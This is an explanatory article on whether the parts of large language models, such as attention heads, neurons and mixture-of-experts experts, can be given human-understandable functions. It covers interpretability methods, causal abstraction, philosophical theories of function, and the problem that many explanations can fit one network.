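# Can the Modules of a Large Language Model Be Given Functions That People Understand?

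## What are the modules of a large language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Engineers choose how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and what arithmetic each one does. Training then adjusts billions of numerical weights (the parameters) in small steps, and this process determines what the layers do with the text, including any division of labour between them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies trained networks to find out how they compute their answers.

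A large language model is already divided into thousands of parts, so perhaps each part has a function that people could describe. How plausible this is depends a great deal on what counts as a part.

### One token's path through a transformer

Today's assistants run on transformers, a network design from 2017. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The list has 5,120 entries in the 32-billion-parameter model of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University on six fully open models. Every token position has its own list, and this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, in two steps:

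h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions, using many attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. At the last position of the prompt, a head with suitable parameters can put most of its attention on "France" and bring information about France to that position. The 32B model has 64 heads in each of its 64 layers, or 4,096 in total.

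The feed-forward step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses another matrix to return the list to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. The same model has 26,624 neurons per layer, about 1.7 million in total. Going by the published widths, the feed-forward matrices hold roughly four fifths of all the weights outside the vocabulary tables.

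After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into 250,624 scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should have one of the highest.

According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform that information and supply facts. This summary is useful, but it covers types of module rather than the function of an individual one, such as head 12 of layer 30.

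Since each step only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the heads and feed-forward layers wrote. A researcher can therefore multiply a single head's contribution by the output matrix to see which tokens' scores it directly raises or lowers. This misses any effect the head has by changing the input to later layers. The textbook picture is still the right place to start, but it is no longer exact for some of the newest leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its current series, describes a residual stream four times the usual width, with four strands that the model mixes between layers in proportions that depend on the input. Kimi (2026), announcing its Kimi K3 model, describes connections that retrieve selectively from earlier layers, whereas the standard design accumulates all their outputs uniformly.

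### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every weight of a feed-forward layer takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that one large network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the standard formula for its output:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the vector arriving from the residual stream, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ is the weight the router assigns to that expert. The router is a small network that scores every expert. The experts with the highest scores run, and the others get a weight of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them.

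If a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest router scores for each token, scores of 2.0, 0.1, 1.2 and −0.5 select experts 1 and 3. If the model normalises those two scores with the usual exponential rule (softmax), the experts' weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the layer adds 0.69 E₁(x) + 0.31 E₃(x) to the stream. The next token gets new scores and perhaps a different pair. The same token also gets new scores in the next layer, which has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next.

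Routing sparsity is the number of experts that run divided by the number available, 2/4 = 0.5 in this example, so a *smaller* value means *sparser* routing. Herbst and colleagues put the older Mixtral-8x7B at 0.25 and Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 0.06. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3, are well below 0.06. *Kimi K3* (2026), the paper on that model, gives its full expert counts.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts run per layer | Routing sparsity |
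|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, 36B version | 36 billion | 4 billion | 8 of 100 | 0.080 |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B version | 375 billion | 23 billion | 8 of 192 | 0.042 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 | 0.023 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 0.016 |
| *Kimi K3* | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 0.018 |

The share of its parameters that a model uses on each token is larger than the share of routed experts it uses (about 3% against 1.6% for DeepSeek's Pro model) because the attention heads, and usually a "shared" expert that bypasses the router, run on every token. The Pro model has 61 layers of 384 routed experts, or 23,424 of these small networks in total, and each token passes through 366 of them.

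Developers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation, not to make models easier to explain. The K2 Team trained its 36B mixture on the same data as its dense 32B model and got within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about one seventh of the active parameters. Training does not require the specialization that the word "expert" suggests. Designers do control how evenly the work is spread across experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a balancing scheme plus a small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence, and Kimi sets the allocation from the distribution of router scores. Neither mechanism refers to subject matter, so any specialty an expert has is a by-product of training.

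The word "expert" has a second use that can mislead. After the main training, both DeepSeek and the K2 Team train separate "experts" in domains such as mathematics or search, then combine them into one model. These experts are complete language models whose subjects are chosen in advance, and they are unrelated to the small networks inside a layer.

Almost all of the largest models with published weights use this design. Besides the models in the table, *K2-Horizon* lists four competitors (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling) with between 428 and 975 billion parameters, and each activates a tenth or less of its parameters per token. It is harder to count how many closed models use the design. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture of experts, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for the architecture.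 The K2 Team's comparison leaves the parameter counts blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

Developers still build dense models at around 30 billion parameters and below. Four of the K2 Team's six models are dense, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family with both dense and MoE models between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. MoE routing is also spreading beyond the feed-forward layer. In the K2 Team's 36B model, a router also picks 4 of 64 "value experts" inside the attention step.

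Some related models divide the work by level. In one kind, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a fast part updates several times for each update of a slow part. The designers intend the slow part to plan and the fast part to work out details. Another kind divides the work by size of text unit. A small network groups individual characters or bytes into chunks, a larger network processes the chunks, and another small network turns the result back into characters. In both cases the hierarchy fixes when a part runs or how much text it handles at once, but it doesn't show whether the slow part actually plans.

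### Three things "module" can mean

An *architectural module* is a part the designers built in, such as an attention head, a layer or an expert. Anyone can list these from the configuration file without running the model.

A *structural module* is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. In a transformer, the neurons of a feed-forward layer are not directly connected to each other, and a neuron affects later ones through the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation and the intervening layers, the strength of the connection between two neurons depends on how well the direction that the earlier one writes lines up with the direction that the later one reads. Structural modules are clusters of neurons that are strongly connected in this sense. Some researchers train models to form them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*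 (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method that gives each neuron a position in space and encourages connections between near neighbours. A cluster that results from such training would be a structural module regardless of its function.

A *functional module* is a set of units, wherever they lie, that together support one kind of task or operation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and, a page later, "Dr" again. A head in an early layer has recorded, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer, working at the second "Dr", finds the position whose preceding token was "Dr", which is where "Okafor" stands, and raises the score of "Okafor" as the next word. (The later of the two is an "induction head".)

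That pair shows how two of the senses differ, since one functional module includes two architectural modules from different layers. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence of the reverse, that a single attention head can do several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse to match the network's own divisions.

A network's structural modules may also differ from its functional ones. Two groups of neurons with no links between them might both recognise French, one by its accents and the other by its common short words, and contribute to the same answer. They would be two structural modules but one functional module. A single tightly connected group could also have two functions, such as matching brackets in code and correcting spelling in prose.

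An expert is an architectural module by construction, but that doesn't show that it is a module in either of the other two senses. As a special case, the first three layers of DeepSeek's models use a fixed formula, a hash of the token's identity, to choose which experts run, regardless of the surrounding text. People can therefore know exactly which tokens reach those experts, but what the experts do with them remains an open question.

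### Why a single neuron rarely has a single meaning

The smallest architectural part is the neuron, and early interpretability researchers hoped to study neurons one at a time. Many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that interfering with the neuron must also change the model's behaviour on each of those things.

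The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. ("Feature" here means, roughly, a recognisable property of the text that the model represents.) Two dimensions and three features are enough to see how this works. Let the features be "this is a chess move", "this is a Welsh place name" and "this is a chemical formula", and give them three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

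chess = (1, 0)

Welsh = (−0.5, 0.87)

chemistry = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a set of features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Stored pair | Reading: chess | Reading: Welsh | Reading: chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
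| chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Welsh | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| chess and Welsh | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, storage is perfect. When two are active, both readings drop to half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. This method therefore works well for features that are rare and seldom occur together, such as chess moves and Welsh place names. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between any two can be far smaller than in this example.

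We can treat the two stored numbers as neurons. The first is 1 for chess and −0.5 for both a Welsh place name and a chemical formula. The second is 0.87 for the place name and −0.87 for the formula. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, although each feature has a definite direction. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the features were muddled together.

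Superposition remains a hypothesis for language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite a 2024 result in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. They also note that the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron does, whereas the residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate all the stream's coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same computation. A single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 300th, is therefore a poor candidate for a module.

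### Tools for looking inside

*Ablation* means removing a part's activity, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an uninformative value such as its average, and recording what the model then does worse. If the model can no longer complete "The capital of France is", the part mattered for that prompt. Ablation can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and some of the damage then comes more from the unfamiliar state than from the loss of the part.

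*Patching* replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. In Sharkey and colleagues' example about capitals, a researcher runs the model on the prompt about Italy, saves one part's activity, inserts it into the same part during the run on France, and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching cannot reveal information the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

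A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is about a country. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that activity, but not that the model uses it.

A *circuit* is a set of parts that together produce a particular behaviour, along with the connections that carry information between them. The two heads that complete "Dr Okafor" form a small circuit. Researchers often look for the smallest set of heads and layers that still reproduces the behaviour on test prompts.

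Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to deal with superposition. An SAE is a small additional network trained to represent a layer's activity using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original activity from those few. In the example above, a good SAE would turn the pair (−0.5, 0.87) into "Welsh place name, strength 1". People can then examine the dictionary entries instead of the neurons, though the rebuilt activity never exactly matches the original.

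### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps, the same ones an engineer would follow with an unfamiliar engine. *Decompose* it into simpler parts. *Describe* what each part does and how the parts interact. *Validate* the descriptions by testing them. (One can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a concept that people already have and looking for the place where the network represents it. Probes serve that purpose.)

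The first step is to divide the model into pieces. The architecture already divides it into neurons, attention heads and layers, but these are often the wrong pieces, which causes much of the field's difficulty. The experts in mixture-of-experts models are another set of built-in pieces. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries are an attempt to find better ones after training.

A description of a part can cover what makes it active, what effects its activity has downstream, or preferably both. "Active on French text" covers only the first. A part that is active on French text could help predict French words, suppress English ones, or prepare for a translation several layers later.

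A description of what a part does is a hypothesis until someone tests it, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. To validate a description, researchers check whether it predicts anything, such as how active the part will be on new text or what will break when someone removes it. In one demanding test, on an image network, researchers replaced the parts they believed detected curves with simple parts built by hand. When a prediction fails, the description may be wrong, or researchers may have divided the network in the wrong places, and they can't tell which from the failure alone.

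## What would count as a functional definition of a module?

A functional definition of a module has to specify which inputs the module responds to, what it computes from them, and how the result affects the model's output. It has to be precise enough that an experiment could show it to be wrong. "These neurons handle brackets" is only a label, because it doesn't specify which brackets and leaves out both the computation and its effect.

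In an invented example, a researcher studying a language model that writes code finds a small group of neurons, here called the bracket module, that becomes active after text such as `print(x`, where an opening bracket hasn't been closed. While these neurons are active, the model gives a higher score to a closing bracket. Whether closing brackets is the module's *function* depends partly on what "function" means, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the 1970s.

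### Two theories of function

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping seems to be its function.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. To explain how the body delivers oxygen, we break that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts, which include the heart's pumping but not its noise. This *causal-role* theory makes functions relative to the capacity under study, so someone explaining how doctors find faulty valves could assign a function to the noise.

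Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function explains why the part is there. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood. In 1984 Ruth Millikan developed this idea into a historical theory, in which an item's function is the effect that led its ancestors to survive and be copied. On this *selected-effect* theory, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so it can malfunction. Malfunction is harder to make sense of if a part's function is just whatever it currently contributes.

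Under the causal-role theory, a researcher needs only the finished network to define the bracket module's function. The researcher picks a capacity, such as writing code that runs, and works out what the module contributes to it. Ablation and patching are tools for doing this.

Applying the selected-effect theory also requires knowing the history of training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the model's error on the current batch of text. If the module's weights ended up as they are because closing brackets reduced that error, Wright's formula fits quite well, but Millikan's fits less well because training adjusts a single network and doesn't breed a population of copies. Either way, the evidence would have to come from versions of the model saved during training, and developers often publish only the last one.

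The theories differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose the module also becomes active after a sad face, `:(`, in a programmer's comment, and the model then adds a stray closing bracket. An exact description of the module's current causal role includes sad faces among its inputs, but responding to them is an error under the selected-effect theory.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, run into the same problem with representation. They adopt three conditions for an internal part to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The third condition is hard to meet if we always prefer the most accurate description of a network, because every error then becomes part of the description and nothing counts as a mistake. They suggest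 two reasons for sometimes preferring a simpler, slightly less accurate description. Simple algorithms may predict better in general, and a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it.

Experiments on finished models measure causal roles, so a functional definition is best read as a claim about the module's causal role, with the known exceptions listed. Calling the sad face an error requires a further argument.

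### Parts, operations and organisation

Stating a part's role in a larger system requires some account of that system. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers whose work dates mostly from the 2000s, hold that explaining a phenomenon means showing how parts produce it through their operations and organisation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this kind. Such explanations are attractive because they also show where one could intervene to change the outcome.

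In the bracket case, the parts might be some attention heads, the module and the output matrix. The heads find earlier brackets, the module combines what they found, and the output matrix turns the result into a score. The organisation of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves. The heads have to write to the residual stream before the module reads from it, so the same parts in another order wouldn't close brackets.

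Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step or study the ion channels underneath, and neither level is uniquely correct. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders get finer or coarser dictionaries depending on their settings, and often regard this as a defect. Williams and colleagues suggest it may only reflect a choice of level. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This standard is still demanding, because a "module" made of half the bracket neurons and half of a set of neurons for French spelling would do badly on all three.

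A functional definition has to specify the *vehicle* of a representation separately from its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the model that represents, here a group of neurons. The content is the condition it stands for, such as "a bracket is open". Researchers use the word "feature" for both, but they need to know the vehicle to choose what to ablate and the content to predict the effect.

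### The tests

The following tests cover the content of a definition as well as the strength of its causal claims.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Records the module's activity on varied text | The module is often active with no bracket open, or inactive with one open |
| Computation | Compares its output with the predicted value | The output follows something else, such as line length |
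| Later use | Patches its output into another run and traces the effect | Later parts are unaffected, or only the indentation changes |
| Necessity | Ablates the module | The model closes brackets as well as before |
| Sufficiency | Replaces activity everywhere else with uninformative values | The model no longer closes brackets |
| Specificity | Measures other behaviours, and ablates random groups of the same size | Other behaviours suffer as much, or random groups matter as much |
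| New inputs | Predicts results on text that played no part in writing the definition | The predictions fail |

Barez and colleagues give formulas for three of these:

necessity = 1 − (score with the module ablated ÷ normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the module intact ÷ normal score

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose the model normally closes brackets correctly on 90% of prompts, but on only 27% after the researcher ablates the module. The module's necessity is 1 − 27/90 = 0.70. If the model closes brackets correctly on 54% of prompts when the researcher overwrites everything except the module, the module's sufficiency is 54/90 = 0.60. If ablation lowers accuracy by 63 percentage points on brackets, 5 on closing quotation marks and 2 on French grammar, the module's specificity is 63/(63 + 5 + 2) = 0.90.

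These numbers are easy to misread. If blind guessing closes 45% of brackets correctly, a module's necessity is only 0.50 even when ablating it reduces the model to guessing. Specificity depends on which control behaviours the researcher chose. The same module can look very specific when the control is French grammar and much less so when the controls are quotation marks and HTML tags. Ablating any fifty neurons may do some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the module with matched controls, which are random components of the same size.

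Low necessity doesn't prove that a module has no function, because another part may do the same job or take over when the module is removed. Low sufficiency is normal for a single module because it depends on earlier parts for its input, so it makes more sense to test the sufficiency of a whole circuit. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They also say that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. A definition can therefore pass to a degree, and should be reported with its scores.

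One proposed direct measure of an explanation's value is how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. Because of the subtraction, a definition of the bracket module gets no credit for predicting that the model will usually close its brackets, since anyone who has seen it write code can guess that.

### Two definitions that pass the same tests

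Suppose the researcher has tested the module on ten thousand short lines of code, and each line has either no open bracket or one. The module was active on every line of the second kind and on none of the first. Two definitions fit perfectly:

- The module detects that a bracket is open.
- The module detects that exactly one bracket is open.

Another ten thousand lines of the same sort would not help. A line with nested brackets does.

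| Text so far | Open brackets | Prediction of "a bracket is open" | Prediction of "exactly one is open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = x` | 0 | inactive | inactive |
| `print(x)` | 0 | inactive | inactive |
| `print(x` | 1 | active | active |
| `print(max(x` | 2 | active | inactive |

The two definitions also give the module different uses. A signal that some bracket is open helps the model decide whether to write a closing bracket. A signal that exactly one is open helps it recognize that the next closing bracket will complete the expression, so that the line can end. A researcher can check the module's use by patching, which here means saving its activity on `print(max(x` and inserting it into a run on `total = x`. The score of a closing bracket should go up if the module signals any open bracket, but should barely change if it signals exactly one, because its signal is then "no" on both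 lines.

Suppose the module is inactive on the nested line, but the model still closes both brackets correctly. Then "exactly one bracket is open" fits the results, and some other part must deal with deeper nesting. But "an odd number of brackets is open" also fits, and the researcher needs a line with three open brackets to distinguish the two. No finite set of tests eliminates every rival definition, but a researcher can think of the plausible ones and choose inputs for which they make different predictions. Nested brackets are common in real code, so a broad sample would have caught this ambiguity, but rarer ones can go unnoticed for a long time.

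### Causal abstraction

The tests so far deal with one module at a time. *Causal abstraction* instead tests a proposed algorithm for the whole task and defines each module's function by its place in that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues work through a small example.

The task is to look at two pairs of symbols and answer yes if the symbols match within both pairs or within neither. With 0s and 1s, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) gets a yes because both pairs match, and (1, 1, 1, 0) gets a no because only the first pair matches.

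The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, which has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first two neurons in the first layer hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. The other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The mapping translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. B₁ is 1 whenever the first two neurons have equal values, B₂ is 1 whenever the other two do, and C is 1 whenever the output is zero. The neurons in the second layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

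On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the answer is no. Suppose we intervene by setting B₁ to the value it would have on (1, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair doesn't match. B₁ becomes 0, which equals B₂, so the answer changes to yes.

We then make the corresponding change in the network. On the original input, the first layer holds (0, 0, 1, 0). On the other input, its first two neurons hold (1, 0). Patching in those two values gives (1, 0, 1, 0). When the rest of the network runs as usual, the output is zero, which means yes under the mapping. The network and the algorithm therefore agree about a situation that no ordinary input produced, where the first two neurons take their values from one input and the other two from another.

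The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this works for every such change. In symbols,

τ(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Mathematicians describe this by saying that the two operations commute. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains it, changing the network and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first and then making the translated change. The same paper points out that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Commuting is therefore a test of accuracy, and it doesn't reward simplicity.

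The weights in this example were chosen by hand. Geiger and colleagues report that when researchers trained a network on a version of the same task, they found no groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable lay along directions that involved many neurons. The usual method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation by gradient descent. Its score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

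### Why an interpretation should follow the wiring

Causal abstraction needs someone to propose an algorithm first. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) starts instead with the way the model divides into parts. It distinguishes the model's *syntax* from its *semantics*. The syntax is the wiring diagram, which records the parts and the connections between them. The semantics is what each part computes once its weights are in place.

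An interpretation then needs two mappings into terms people understand. One goes straight from a part in the diagram to an explanation. The other goes from the function the part computes to an explanation of that behaviour. Both routes have to arrive at the same place:

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ maps each part of the diagram to the function it computes, I_C assigns explanations to functions, and I_S assigns explanations to parts of the diagram. The small circle means that the right-hand step is applied first.

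An explanation with only the structural mapping is a set of unchecked labels. Two parts that compute the same thing could get different names just because they sit in different layers. An explanation with only the behavioural mapping describes what the model does but not how. For example, one code model might keep a count of open brackets while another has memorised many common lines. They behave alike on familiar code, so "closes brackets" describes both, but the memorising model will fail on unfamiliar code. Predicting that failure requires an explanation that traces how the model's parts are connected.

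Researchers can follow a model's structure without accepting the layers and heads as the designers drew them. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the basic units of computation are functional rather than architectural, and they allow researchers to redraw the diagram as long as the model's behaviour stays the same. Their example is a classifier that names both an animal and its colour. Redrawing its diagram separates two mechanisms that were tangled together in the original, and each gets a short description.

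They recognise that consistency alone is easy to achieve, since calling every part "a mathematical function" is true but useless. They therefore require each description to contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct what the part computes, within a chosen margin of error. Among interpretations that meet this requirement, they prefer the one with the shortest total description, counting the wiring, the parts and the work of relating the parts to human concepts. This gives a principled reason to prefer "a bracket is open" to ten thousand lines of code.

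The length of the wiring and the parts can be measured, but the effort of relating them to human concepts depends on the person. Whether a module's function can be put into familiar words at all is a separate question. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a compressed model could have parts that are harder to understand. They prove theorems about what a good division would look like, but largely leave the automated search for one to future work.

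### Many explanations for one network

These tests are less reassuring because more than one explanation can pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible subnetwork, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these subnetworks that were consistent with the neuron's activity. There were 536 ways per subnetwork on average, or 45,543 in total.

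They also worked in the opposite direction, as causal abstraction does. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR, searched the network for places where the intermediate steps could be located, and found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiments with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of subnetwork interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

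Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations, which attribute different steps to the same network or put the same steps in different places. Explanatory pluralism of the kind Williams and colleagues defend doesn't reconcile them. A cell-level and an organ-level account of the heart can both be true because they describe different levels, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same type for the same behaviour.

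One reply is that XOR is too easy. It has only four possible inputs (plus some added noise), so there are few ways to expose a wrong explanation, whereas a module in a language model processes an enormous variety of text. The experiments give this reply some support, since networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four gates. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

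Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if the explanations are equally good for prediction and control. This is reasonable up to a point, but the two definitions of the bracket module were also equally good until the first line with nested brackets. People want explanations of AI systems largely for untested situations, where rival explanations are most likely to give different predictions.

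A subnetwork that works in isolation has passed only a sufficiency test, and testing for necessity as well would probably shorten the list of 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone can decide between explanations, because rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node seems arbitrary.

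In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network has, in principle, a single ideal explanation, consisting of the computations it performs over the representations it has learned. They consider a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. If they are right, at most one of the conflicting accounts of the XOR network is true. Researchers would still have to determine which one, and the 159 mappings had already matched the network's intermediate steps under intervention.

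### Mappings that make anything fit

Another weakness of causal abstraction is in the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, practically any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof requires only mild conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every output can be reached from some internal state.

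Those two conditions let the mapping do all the computation. If each internal state belongs to just one input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify that input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and select an internal state that produces the required answer. We then learn nothing about the network from the test. Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary physical object implements any finite computation if the notion of implementation is loose enough.

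Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, which are more striking than the theorem. They used prompts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which had never been trained and couldn't do the task at all.

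One remedy is to restrict the mapping, usually to rotations or other linear functions. In the same experiments, linear mappings fitted well only once the model had learned the task, as they should in a useful test. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and there is evidence that some do not, so the restriction could hide real functions. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

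A second remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. When the researchers trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it did poorly. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that disputes about which mappings to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction. A mapping that has only memorised the answers for familiar names tends to fail on unfamiliar ones, so testing it on held-out text exposes the problem even before anyone settles how networks store information.

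Restricting the mapping to linear functions isn't enough either. A feature has an input side (which inputs set it to which value) and an output side (what its value does to the answer). *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can take the input side from one direction in the model's activity and the output side from another, and join them into a feature that the model never uses. The paper's example is a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent English model follows this rule, but the mapping made it look as though one did.

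Their other case is one that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, switching off its "carry" variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activity in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, where swaps had this effect. Ablating that part lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random two-dimensional parts left it at about 99.1%. So this "carry variable" could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without it.

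The ablation isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but the geometry supports the same conclusion. The grammatical number of a subject is a genuine feature, and the activity for ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where an intervention produces singular and plural verbs. For the supposed carry variable, ordinary sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along another at right angles to it. A successful swap shows that researchers can use a direction to change the model's answer, but showing that the model itself uses that direction also requires the necessity test and a check of where the activity lies without intervention.

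## Why would modularity make a network easier to explain?

Testing a single functional definition takes a lot of work, and a large model has thousands of parts. If those parts formed modules that interacted little with each other, researchers could study each module separately and would have far fewer interactions to trace. This argument is much older than language models, and its best-known version comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence.

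### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observed that complex systems are often hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. Cells form tissues, for example, and tissues form organs. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building. We can write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix. If we list the cubicles room by room,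 the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and all the others are small or zero.

In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures, so after the first few hours we can predict it with one thermometer per room rather than one per cubicle.

We can estimate how much modularity simplifies a network by counting the pairs of units that might interact. A thousand units have 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 such pairs. Ten modules of a hundred units have 4,950 pairs each, or 49,500 in total. If each of the 45 pairs of modules adds one interaction, the total is 49,545, about a tenth of the original number. With a hundred interactions between each pair of modules, the total is still only 54,000. But if every unit interacts with every unit in the other modules, this adds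 450,000 interactions, and the total is 499,500 again.

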